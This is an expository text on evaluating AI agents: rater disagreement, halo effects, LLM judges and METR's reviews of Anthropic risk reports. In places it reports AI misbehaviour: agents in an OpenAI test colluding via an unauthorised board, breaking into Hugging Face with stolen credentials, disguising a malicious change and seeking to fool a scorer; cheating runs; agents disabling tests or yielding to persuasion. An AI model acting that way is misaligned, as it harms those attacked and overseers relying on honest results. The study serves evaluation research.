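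In the batch of 10 August, reviewer B scored 112 of 260 recordings, or 43%. B's severity therefore lowered the batch average by 0.43 × 0.79, or about 0.34 standard deviations. Between 9 May and 10 August the agent improved by about 0.48, but the raw average rose by only 0.13. Over the whole period, the raw scores showed almost no trend (0.002 standard deviations a month), while the corrected scores rose by 0.102 a month. Scores from reviewer A alone rose by 0.124 a month, which supports the correction because a change of reviewers cannot affect that figure.

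A single correction for each reviewer would not have been enough, because the gap between A and B varied with what they were scoring. B scored delays 1.40 standard deviations lower than A did, but conversation structure only 0.13 lower. B was more lenient about critical failures, reporting them in 2.0% of interviews compared with A's 5.0%. The two reviewers agreed on items that record an event, such as whether the video froze, but disagreed on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. This is a good reason to start with the observable act when scoring cases like the deleted test.

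The correction is only approximate because it subtracts one average gap between A and B, and the gap varied from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across batches, more than chance would explain. If both reviewers had become more lenient at the same rate, the agent would have seemed to improve even if it had not. Zhang and Esposito had to assume that this did not happen. Having the reviewers rescore old recordings would have tested that assumption. The mix of candidates also changed during the study. But support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues, which is independent evidence that the agent improved.

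Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two raters and keeping at least one rater the same across all batches. They advise treating each version of an LLM judge as a separate rater. An evaluator who upgrades the judge during a study should therefore have the old and new versions score some of the same transcripts.

### Three psychiatrists with one rubric

Expert raters do not necessarily agree with each other. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health, without knowing which model had written each response. They scored eight qualities from 1 to 5, using a rubric that described each score in detail. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences.

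The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses:

ICC = *V*(responses)/(*V*(responses) + *V*(raters) + *V*(residual))

Here *V*(responses) is the variance due to some responses being better than others, and *V*(raters) is the variance due to some raters being stricter overall. *V*(residual) covers everything else, including differences in how raters rank the responses. An ICC of 1 means the rating depends only on the response, and one near 0 means the rating gives almost no information about the response.

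The ICC ranged from 0.087 for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers" to 0.295 for "active listening". By the guidelines the study used, anything below 0.40 is poor. These are figures for a single rater, and averaging several raters gives a more reliable score. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of the mean of *k* raters from the reliability *R* of one:

*R*ₖ = *kR*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*R*)

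For three raters, it predicts 0.22 for boundaries and 0.56 for active listening, which matches the study's published figures for the average of all three. Rearranging the formula gives the number of raters needed for a chosen reliability:

*k* = *R*ₖ(1 − *R*)/(*R*(1 − *R*ₖ))

An average score with a reliability of 0.7 would require 6 raters for active listening and 25 for boundaries. The confidence intervals for the ICCs give ranges of 4 to 9 and 17 to 44. The calculation assumes that new raters would resemble the first three, all of whom trained in the United States. Few evaluators could afford to have 25 psychiatrists rate every response, and reviewing the "boundaries" item itself would be cheaper.

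The psychiatrists disagreed about boundaries because they used different standards. Expert C gave high scores only if the model explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Few responses did so, and C scored 332 of the 360 as 2. Expert A was satisfied if a response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 responses that A scored 4, C scored 163 as 2.

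Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration or adjudication would solve this. They argue that the experts understood the task but had different clinical philosophies, and that there is no correct answer for discussion to uncover. They also warn that longer training might produce conformity rather than independent judgement.

This is convincing about what an AI should have to disclose, but a better rubric could still remove part of the disagreement. It could have separate items for whether the response says it comes from an AI, says it is not from a professional, and suggests professional help. A and C would probably agree on each item. They would still disagree about which of these a good response must contain, but readers could see that disagreement instead of inferring it from scores of 4 and 2.

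Some of the disagreement may also come from individual psychiatrists rating inconsistently. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so nobody knows how often they would have repeated their own ratings.

### Raters from different backgrounds

Raters' personal backgrounds may also affect their judgements. In the DICES-350 dataset, 104 people each rated the same 350 conversations, for a total of 36,400 safety ratings. The conversations came from people who were trying to provoke unsafe replies from LaMDA, an early Google chatbot model. A Rasch analysis of such ratings estimates how harmful each conversation is and how tolerant each rater is at the same time. In its simplest form,

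probability that a rater flags a conversation = σ(*h* − *s*)

where *h* is the harmfulness of the conversation, *s* is the rater's tolerance and σ is the same function as in METR's time-horizon curve. A rater whose tolerance equals the conversation's harmfulness has a 50% chance of flagging it. A rater who is one unit more tolerant has a 27% chance.

A version of this analysis that also included the raters' race and gender and the conversation topic found differences by race. Asian raters flagged 39.1% of conversations as unsafe, White raters 28.7% and other raters 33.9%. Age and gender made no clear difference. With only 21 Asian and 25 White raters, the size of the racial gap is very uncertain. The gap also varied by topic, so a single correction for each group would be as unsuitable as one for reviewer B.

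The researchers also simulated panels of different sizes, and average reliability rose from 62% for panels of three to 70% for panels of ten. Diverse panels did better, but they also tended to be larger, so the simulation does not show how much diversity contributed. The researchers calculated reliability by comparing pairs of raters, so the 70% is not equivalent to the 0.7 in the Spearman-Brown calculation.

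### When to keep disagreement

Zhang and Esposito treat differences between reviewers as an error to remove, while Jafari and colleagues want to preserve them. Both approaches are reasonable because the disagreements have different causes:

| Cause | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A rater missed something | The log settles the question | Adjudicate and correct the label |
| A rater is inconsistent | The same rater gives a different answer later | Clarify the rubric or average more ratings |
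| Raters share a standard but differ in strictness | One rater is regularly lower on the same items | Estimate the gap from overlapping transcripts and subtract it |
| Raters have different standards | Each can state a rule and applies it consistently | Report the results under each standard |

Averaging scores is misleading when evaluators use different standards. If A scores a response 4 and C scores it 2, the average is 3, which neither gave. A company that releases any model averaging at least 3 would in effect overrule C without deciding to. Jafari and colleagues propose that experts state their approach before they start, so readers can see which standard each rating reflects.

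Whoever decides whether to release a model still needs a single answer, and reporting the ratings separately makes that person choose a standard openly. Jafari and colleagues also suggest using disagreement as a signal for further human review. This seems sensible for safety, since disagreement in their study was greatest for responses about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts and smallest for those about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The difference was modest, however. On the five-point scale, ratings were on average 0.60 points from the group's mean for suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for ADHD.

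Keeping disagreement between raters is much harder to justify for factual questions. If one rater says that the agent deleted a test and another says it did not, one of them is wrong, and reporting both views would only keep that error in the results.

### Motive in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified vulnerability and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. In an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs, an agent cannot break in that way. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

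METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was joint work by two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, so it provides one shared reading of the records rather than separate readings from METR and Redwood. OpenAI's own report drew partly on this work, so agreement between the two reports would not be fully independent confirmation.

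The joint team inferred the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents already knew how to generate the flags, but they wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the specified vulnerability. Information about the scorer could have helped them make their cheating look legitimate.

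The evidence came from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, and from more than 70,000 messages and files. An AI model labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. Because most agents had both motives, these counts are weak evidence of which mattered more. The model also judged the main motive to be the scorer for around 60% of the agents and solutions or records for roughly 30%. This supports the team's inference, but METR considered the two motives hard to separate in many cases and had no time to check the labels carefully.

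Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, writes that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". The agents' recorded reasoning about altering transcripts was about fooling the automated scorer. Estimates of how many agents wanted to do this depended on the definition. A classifier with a narrow definition found clear interest in tampering with transcripts in at least 20% of agents. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also counted some other kinds of tampering with the scorer.

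One case resembles the deleted test. An agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made it look harmless. METR considered this plainly malicious and deceptive, but the AI-generated summary of the transcript did not clearly describe it that way. A second AI reviewer judged that the first might even have overstated the concern, on the grounds that other agents had approved the change and, as far as the agent knew, the project's owner might have approved it too. The AI reviewers and METR agreed on what the agent had done but differed on what it knew and whether it had permission.

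Both AI reviewers may have been biased. METR did its analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and warned that METR's account might therefore be too charitable to the agents.

People who accept the same facts also disagree about what they mean. One of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A reader replied that the agents might simply have been trying very hard to complete their task. Some of the records do not fit that explanation well, because agents risked or ended their own runs to gather information for others. But several of those agents believed that they had already lost their chance of passing, so they had little to lose by helping others. One researcher told the team that the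 agents' training had included cooperation with other agents, which could also explain this behaviour.

Evaluators could help distinguish these explanations with an experiment, such as telling the agents that the scorer ignores transcripts and seeing whether they still attack. METR could not run such an experiment on the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

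## Assessing patterns across dimensions

A cross-dimension pattern is a relation between scores on different dimensions, either for the same transcripts or for the same models. For example, transcripts that score low on honesty may also score low on compliance, or the models that solve the most tasks may also break the most rules. A panel can use such patterns to find scoring errors and behaviour that an average hides, and to test whether two dimensions measure different things.

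The panel needs the scores for each transcript because averages don't show whether the same transcripts failed on more than one dimension. Suppose that 90 of 100 transcripts pass on honesty and 90 pass on compliance. The same 10 transcripts may have failed both, which suggests one kind of incident, or 20 different transcripts may have failed one each, which suggests two separate problems.

### Combinations that contradict each other

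The cheapest check is to search the results for labels that cannot both be right. A panel can list these combinations before scoring starts:

| Combination | What to check |
|---|---|
| No unauthorised act, but the agent concealed an unauthorised act | Whether the act took place, and whether a failed attempt counts |
| Task solved, but the agent refused throughout | Whether the grader accepts empty answers |
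| Policy obeyed, but the agent issued a forbidden refund | Whether the policy rater saw the database record |
| Honest final report, but the agent reported a failed test as passed | Whether the honesty rater saw the test output |

A contradiction shows that something is wrong with a label or the rubric, but someone has to read the log to find out what. Some odd combinations of labels are legitimate. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) gave raters the example of an agent that confirms a customer's request correctly and then applies it to the wrong item. The agent fails the task but complies with the policy.

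Finding no contradictions is only weak evidence that the labels are right, because a rater who scores everything from one general impression will seldom contradict themselves.

### Behaviour among successes and failures

Kirgis and colleagues recommend counting how often a behaviour occurs among successes and among failures before any more complicated analysis. Suppose an agent passes 124 of 200 tasks (62%), and rubric scoring shows that it disabled a test in 40 transcripts. The share of tasks it passed legitimately could be as low as 45% if 34 of those transcripts were successes, but no lower than 59% if only six were.

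The count is also a check on the rubric. If a rubric for harmful mistakes flags more successes than failures, the rubric may be poor, the grader may be passing bad work, or some other factor may be affecting both.

A risk ratio compares the chance of success with and without the behaviour:

risk ratio = P(success | behaviour)/P(success | no behaviour)

The agent succeeded in 34 of the 40 transcripts flagged for disabling a test (85%) and in 90 of the other 160 (56.25%). Its success rate was therefore about 1.5 times as high in the flagged transcripts.

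A risk ratio does not show that the behaviour caused the success or failure. In this invented example, an agent checks its work mostly on hard tasks:

| Tasks | Success when the agent checked | Success when it did not | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) | 1.13 |
| Hard | 32 of 80 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 1.33 |
| All | 50 of 100 (50%) | 70 of 100 (70%) | 0.71 |

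The agent succeeds more often on both kinds of task when it checks its work, yet the overall ratio makes checking look harmful. Kirgis and colleagues therefore suggest statistical models that account for the task and the AI model, and advise against causal claims without an experiment. To test whether checking helps, an evaluator could tell the agent to check its work on a randomly chosen half of the attempts.

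### Persuasion on τ-Bench Airline

An average can also hide a difference in behaviour. On τ-Bench Airline, GPT-4 Turbo gave way to persuasion about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their pass^5 scores were similar because pass^5 counts all failures the same. An agent that forgets to add a bag and an agent that grants a forbidden refund both fail the task, but the refund costs the airline money, and other customers can learn to ask for one.

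Kirgis and colleagues' rubric for the LLM judge counts a case only if:

- a clear policy forbids what the customer wants
- the customer presses for it, for example by asking for an exception or repeating the request
- the agent then breaks the policy to satisfy the customer.

An agent that wrongly cancels a booking before the customer has pressed for anything does not count as persuaded. An agent can therefore be highly resistant to persuasion and still violate the policy, so a panel would need a separate count of all policy violations.

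An invented example shows how imprecise a ratio from 13 tasks is. Suppose customers persuaded one agent on eight of the tasks and another on two. The risk ratio is 4, and the standard error of its logarithm is

SE = √(1/8 − 1/13 + 1/2 − 1/13) ≈ 0.69

The 95% interval runs from about 1 to 15, so a fourfold difference is a reason to test both agents on more persuasion tasks.

### The halo effect

The halo effect occurs when a rater's general impression of someone affects the score they give for every quality. The psychologist Edward Thorndike (1920) found it in US Army ratings of officers. The army told superiors to judge physique, intelligence, leadership and character independently, but a superior who thought well of an officer tended to rate him highly on all four. Thorndike also thought it unreasonable that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63.

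An evaluator reading a transcript can make the same mistake. They may give a high honesty score to an agent that is polite and explains its work clearly, without comparing its claims with the log. If they then give it a high compliance score too, the two scores seem to confirm each other, although both come from the same impression.

Scores for two qualities may correlate highly because the qualities really do occur together, so a high correlation doesn't prove a halo effect. For example, an agent that breaks a rule has a reason to hide it, so dishonesty and non-compliance will often appear in the same transcript.

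### Testing whether dimensions are distinct

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a way to distinguish these explanations. It requires at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods. In an AI evaluation, the traits are the dimensions, and each rater can count as a method. Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

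1. Measurements of the same trait by different methods correlate clearly.
2. This correlation is higher than the one between different traits measured by different methods.
3. It is also higher than the one between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits relate to each other in the same pattern whichever methods are involved.

Many psychological tests agreed poorly with other measures of the same trait. In one study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their honesty ratings correlated at only 0.12 with a word-association test of honesty. The low correlation suggests that the ratings reflected something other than honesty, that the word-association test was poor, or both, so the 0.74 alone doesn't show that courteous children are honest.

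An unreliable measure correlates weakly with everything, so a low correlation does not prove that two dimensions are distinct. If two measures have reliabilities *R*₁ and *R*₂ and independent errors, their correlation can be at most about

√(*R*₁*R*₂)

Given their reliabilities, the two measures of honesty could not be expected to correlate above √(0.80 × 0.38), or 0.55, so unreliability alone does not explain a correlation of 0.12. The limit was much lower for the psychiatrists who rated AI responses, because their single ratings had reliabilities of only 0.087 for boundaries and 0.295 for active listening. If one psychiatrist scored boundaries and another scored active listening, the correlation could not be expected to exceed 0.16, even if the two qualities were identical.

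#### A worked example

Suppose raters A and B each score 100 transcripts for honesty and compliance, with these invented correlations:

| | A: honesty | A: compliance | B: honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: compliance | 0.80 | | |
| B: honesty | 0.45 | 0.40 | |
| B: compliance | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.77 |

Raters A and B's honesty scores correlate at 0.45, but A's own honesty and compliance scores correlate at 0.80. If honesty and compliance were really that closely related, A's honesty scores should also correlate strongly with B's compliance scores, but that correlation is only 0.38. The correlation is about 0.4 higher when both scores come from A, so the panel should suspect that the rater is inflating it before concluding that honest agents are compliant. B's scores show the same problem.

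With 100 transcripts, the 95% interval is roughly 0.28 to 0.59 for the correlation of 0.45 and 0.72 to 0.86 for the correlation of 0.80, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. With 20 transcripts, the intervals would overlap.

The scores also barely distinguish the two dimensions. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), which applied Campbell and Fiske's method to personality tests taken by AI models, required the correlation for the same trait to exceed the correlations with other traits by more than 0.40 on average. In this example, the gap for honesty across raters is 0.06 (0.45 minus the average of 0.40 and 0.38).

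To test for a halo effect, the panel should have A score honesty again with the compliance rubric and all earlier scores hidden. A should see the transcripts in a new order, after several weeks, so that A is less likely to remember them. If the new honesty scores correlate less with A's old compliance scores and more with B's honesty scores, a halo effect probably inflated the 0.80. If nothing changes, A may have formed the same impression again, so having a new rater score only honesty would be a stronger test.

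Panels can also reduce the problem from the start. The old textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* advises judges to rate everyone on one ability before moving on to the next.

The methods in such a matrix can be different ways of prompting a model as well as different raters. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes asking a model the same thing directly, in different words, in another language and while it plays a character. A trait that appears under only one of these conditions may come from the prompt rather than the model.

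Comparisons between models use much less data than comparisons between transcripts. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) built its matrix from one set of scores per model. With 25 models, a correlation of 0.50 has a 95% interval of about 0.13 to 0.75. Models from the same developer are also not fully independent cases.

### Halo in LLM judges

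*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured the halo effect in 12 LLM judges that scored 977 Portuguese-language essays on five skills. Good writers tend to do well on all five, so the raw correlations between skills would exaggerate it. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to predict each score from essay quality, judge severity and skill difficulty, and then correlated the parts of the scores that the model could not predict. The average correlation was 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges.

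Trained human raters had scored between 0.00 and 0.26 on a different set of essays, which suggested that LLM judges were worse. The result reversed when the LLM judges scored the same kinds of essays as the human raters, on the same traits:

| Essay set | Median LLM judge | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| ASAP set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

There is no good evidence that LLM judges show more halo than trained people, and Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved. The human raters' figures rose from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59 only because the second analysis included the LLM judges, so halo figures from different studies are not comparable.

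Scoring each skill in a separate request lowered the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16 for six cheaper judges, and five of the six improved. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also has its LLM judges assess one criterion at a time in its main tests, partly to avoid the halo effect.

Halo could matter a great deal in audits that score many behaviours at once. Anthropic's Petri, for example, uses one model to probe another and an LLM judge to score the conversations on dozens of behaviours, including deception. Sunkavalli's results do not show how well the dimensions separate in an audit like this, because every essay provides some evidence of grammar and structure, while most conversations contain no deception or sabotage.

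As with kappa, a correlation for such rare behaviour depends on a few transcripts. If a judge flags two of 100 transcripts for deception and two for sabotage, the correlation is 1 if both transcripts are the same, 0.49 if one is and −0.02 if neither is. Auditors should therefore publish how many transcripts the judge flagged on both dimensions in each pair, so that reviewers can read those transcripts.

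Scoring each behaviour in a separate request would be expensive. At UK AISI's rate of about £30 for one question about 90 long transcripts, asking separately about 36 behaviours in 1,000 transcripts would cost about £12,000. Doing this for a random 100 transcripts would cost about £1,200 and would show whether scoring all the behaviours in one request had made the dimensions look more alike.

### Four evaluators on τ²-bench

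Im tested whether automatic evaluators measure the dimensions people use them for. Agents based on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini handled airline and retail customers in τ²-bench, a later version of τ-Bench, producing 2,160 transcripts. Four evaluators scored all of them:

- the benchmark's native scoring, which compares the final database and the agent's actions with an answer key
- an LLM judge that read the transcript
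- the same judge with the company's policy document
- a rule-based check of whether the agent changed the database when the task called for a change, and left it alone otherwise.

The LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini, gave the same verdict both times on 98.2% of transcripts but agreed with native scoring on only 56.2%. It passed about 96% of all transcripts, including 929 of the 1,007 that native scoring marked as failed. Cohen's kappa between the two is about 0.07, so they agreed barely more often than by chance.

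Im and a colleague also labelled 120 transcripts on three dimensions without seeing any automatic scores. The table gives each evaluator's estimated agreement with these labels, weighted to represent all the transcripts:

| Evaluator | Task handled correctly | Policy obeyed | Database changed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| LLM judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% |
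| LLM judge with policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% |
| Rule-based check | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% |
| Always answering "yes" | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% |

The LLM judge agrees with people more often on policy than on the other dimensions, but this does not show that it is best suited to checking policy. The last row shows that the agents usually complied, so labeling every transcript compliant would match people's judgments at least as often as the judge does. No other evaluator beat this baseline on policy. Giving the judge the policy document did not help, although it should have improved the policy scores most.

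The intervals overlap, so the evaluators are not necessarily worse than the baseline. The human labels for policy are also unreliable, which limits how closely any evaluator can agree with them. The two annotators reached a kappa of only 0.31 even after meeting to agree on the criterion, and then settled their remaining differences together.

In 11 of the labelled transcripts, the agent changed the database when it should not have. The LLM judge passed all 11 and the rule-based check caught them all. This is the study's most striking result, but it is partly due to how Im selected the 11. A transcript counted only if the agent had made a change that the task did not call for, which is exactly what the rule checks. The 53 transcripts in which people found any error in how the agent handled the database are a fairer test. Native scoring failed 40 of them and the rule-based check failed 24.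 The errors that the rule-based check missed were mostly changes with the wrong content or timing.

A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave failing verdicts to 34 of the 53 and passed six of the 11 forbidden changes. When given the policy document, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 transcripts that people considered correct on every dimension. A panel that uses an LLM judge for policy should therefore check the judge's verdicts on compliant transcripts as well as on violations.

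### Patterns that arise by chance

A panel that compares every dimension with every other will probably find some patterns that are due to chance. Ten dimensions form 10 × 9/2 = 45 pairs. Even if none of the dimensions are related, about two pairs on average will look significant at the 5% level. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 90%. An audit with 36 dimensions has 630 pairs and would produce about 32 false alarms.

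A halo effect can make nearly every pair of dimensions correlate. A significant correlation is then unremarkable, and pairs that correlate much more or less strongly than the rest are more informative.

A panel can best guard against chance findings by choosing a few patterns in advance, or by looking for patterns in half of the transcripts and testing them on the other half. It can also correct the *p*-values, for example with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest *p*-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result that is no longer significant.

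Im used this method to test safeguards that check an agent's planned database changes and can block them. The eight comparisons covered two models, two kinds of business and two measures. The strongest result was that the safeguards seemed to harm GPT-4.1's work for retail customers. In matched attempts, 17 outcomes went from success to failure and four went from failure to success (*p* = 0.030). Holm's method raises this *p*-value to 8 × 0.030 = 0.24, so the result is not good evidence of harm.

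The result still gave Im a reason to read the transcripts. In one, the safeguard rejected a valid order change five times, mostly because it could not confirm the order's status. It received only the first 800 characters of each message, and the status began at character 950. In another, it rejected valid requests because the messages that verified the customer's identity had dropped out of its input. Im did not measure how much of the overall difference these faults explain, but the transcripts show that they occurred, regardless of the *p*-value.

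## What makes reviewers independent

An outside reviewer may still be in a poor position to challenge a developer's result. They may depend on the developer for their next contract, see only the evidence the developer selects, or need its permission to publish. They may also make the same mistakes as the first evaluator. Reviewers therefore need four kinds of independence:

- money and employment, so that their income and career do not depend on the developer
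- access, so that they can see what the developer sees
- publication, so that they control the text and decide whether it appears
- judgement, so that they do not repeat the first evaluator's errors.

Reviewers often have one kind of independence and lack another. UK AISI is a government body, so it does not rely on AI companies for income. But *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that UK AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public, but Anthropic could veto publication. The internal team that reviews Anthropic's risk reports may see more than METR does, but its members work for Anthropic.

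### Panels that share their errors

Suppose three reviewers decide whether a transcript shows deception, and each is right 80% of the time. If they err independently, the majority is right whenever all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If three reviewers are each right on 80% of transcripts and their errors are independent, the majority verdict is right 89.6% of the time. If they always err on the same transcripts, the majority is right only 80% of the time, so the second and third reviewers don't improve accuracy.

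Most panels are probably somewhere in between. Suppose all three reviewers misjudge the same 10% of transcripts, perhaps because the rubric is wrong about such cases, and err independently on the rest. To be right 80% of the time overall, each must be right on 8/9 of the other transcripts.

| How the reviewers err | Majority right | Unanimous verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 89.6% | 1.5% |
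| Half of each reviewer's errors come from transcripts that mislead everyone | 86.9% | 13.8% |
| Always together | 80.0% | 20.0% |

When reviewers share half of their errors, the panel's accuracy falls by less than three percentage points, but a unanimous verdict becomes about nine times as likely to be wrong. This matters because people tend to stop checking once everyone agrees. A bigger panel doesn't solve the problem. Five independent reviewers would reach 94.2% accuracy, but if 10% of transcripts mislead every reviewer, no number of reviewers can raise the majority's accuracy above 90%.

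LLM judges are especially likely to share errors because many learned from similar text. Three runs of the same model are an extreme case. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's tests, a majority vote over three runs raised accuracy only slightly, as expected if a model repeats most of its mistakes.

Judges from different companies may do better, but the 25 sound airline tasks are too few to tell. If GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had erred independently on those tasks, they would have shared about 12 × 9/25 = 4.3 false alarms. They shared six or seven, but independent errors would produce at least six about 16% of the time.

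A panel can measure how independent its judges are by giving them transcripts with well-established labels. If two judges each err on 20% of the transcripts and their errors are independent, they should both err on about 4%. If they both err on the same 12%, a second opinion is worth much less than it seems. For important reviews, METR recommends using several different LLMs and having people verify their verdicts.

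### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. METR published reviews of three of these arguments between October 2025 and May 2026. It assessed whether the reasoning was sound and whether Anthropic had provided enough information, and it said whether it agreed. METR calls an issue "significant" if it creates real uncertainty about a claim and "critical" if it would make METR reject the main conclusion. METR reported no critical issues in its final reviews.

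METR reviewed arguments and evidence and drew on its own measurements of the models' abilities. It does not describe re-running any of Anthropic's tests.

#### October 2025: Claude Opus 4 and 4.1

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concerns sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Over about two months, METR read the full report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, samples of data from tests of the models' behaviour, and internal evidence about the models' autonomy. Anthropic also completed a checklist of assumptions that METR's assessment depended on.

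METR wanted to check those answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It managed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies. It also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the computing effort behind its models had grown.

METR agreed that the risk from both models was very low, but it had three significant objections:

- Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might pursue a simple hidden goal without ever writing about it.
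- Anthropic was too confident that Opus 4 had not recognised its behavioural tests as tests, which could have made it behave better than usual.
- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some of the harmful actions it considered.

The most useful result of the review came from METR asking a follow-up question instead of accepting the checklist. Anthropic had first told METR that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing about misbehaviour may learn to leave it out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report.

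Between drafts, METR's list fell from six significant and 17 minor issues to three significant and nine minor ones. These totals do not show exactly how many problems Anthropic fixed, because some issues on the final list were new. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, a post on LessWrong, largely agrees with METR and the internal reviewers but does not endorse every concern.

METR also checked the redactions, judged them reasonable and confirmed that the public version marked each one. Readers could not see the redacted text, but they had an outside reviewer's assurance that the redactions did not conceal problems elsewhere in the report.

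#### March 2026: Claude Opus 4.6

For the next sabotage report, METR saw the five passages that Anthropic planned to redact, a draft of another internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer before the release would not have had that evidence.

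METR had two main objections. The first was that Anthropic relied on artificial test scenarios without studying in depth whether the model recognised them, so METR was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals. The second was that there had been misbehaviour in other tests, including METR's own. METR had found 19 cheating runs by Opus 4.6 and five by Opus 4.5 in its time-horizon measurements, although it had not searched for them in exactly the same way for both models.

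The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, which METR did not trust to detect dangerous new abilities.

Anthropic revised the report after seeing METR's first draft, and METR then dropped two significant and six minor issues from its review. For example, METR had objected that Anthropic treated reinforcement learning (training through rewards) as the main possible source of dangerous goals, when earlier training could also produce them. After the revision, METR moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's training was unlikely to create such goals. METR published both versions of its review and recommends the first because it covers the report it originally received.

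METR dropped or downgraded other objections because of information that Anthropic gave it privately. Readers can see that this information satisfied METR, but they often can't see the information itself. Anthropic also told METR about methodological problems in one of its experiments, which made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the others. Re-running a few of them could have tested that suspicion.

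#### May 2026: automated research

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) was the most critical of the three. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's main evidence was the same survey of 16 employees, which asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffold.

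This time METR saw the survey questions, summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with staff, another internal review and some results from internal monitoring. It concluded that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, for several reasons:

- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as less than 50%. Someone who put the chance at 40% would give the same answer as someone who put it at 1%.
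- A heading in the survey referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which could encourage low answers.
- Anthropic followed up with employees whose answers implied a higher risk, so any pressure to reconsider went in one direction.
- METR's earlier experiments had made it doubt that people judge AI's effects on their own work accurately.
- AI could speed up AI research dramatically without fully automating it, for example if people set the direction and AI did everything else.

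METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and on the fact that, after months of public use, there were no credible reports of the model automating research in any dangerous field. If METR had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, it would probably have disagreed.

The survey also shows how a reviewer can repeat a developer's error. Anthropic had reported that none of the 16 participants thought the model met the threshold. Five of them had first answered differently, and METR wrote in March that all five had changed their minds after the follow-up. While preparing the May review, METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The correct result was 15 answers of "unlikely" and one missing answer. METR had been sceptical of the survey in March, but without the original answers it repeated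 Anthropic's mistake.

METR expected Anthropic to correct the count and to mention that the survey asked only about "modest" improvements. It wrote an updated review on that assumption but again recommends the original.

#### What Anthropic controlled

All three reviews went through Anthropic before publication, under a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic changed nothing in the October or May reviews. In the March review, METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6. METR considered the lost detail unimportant.

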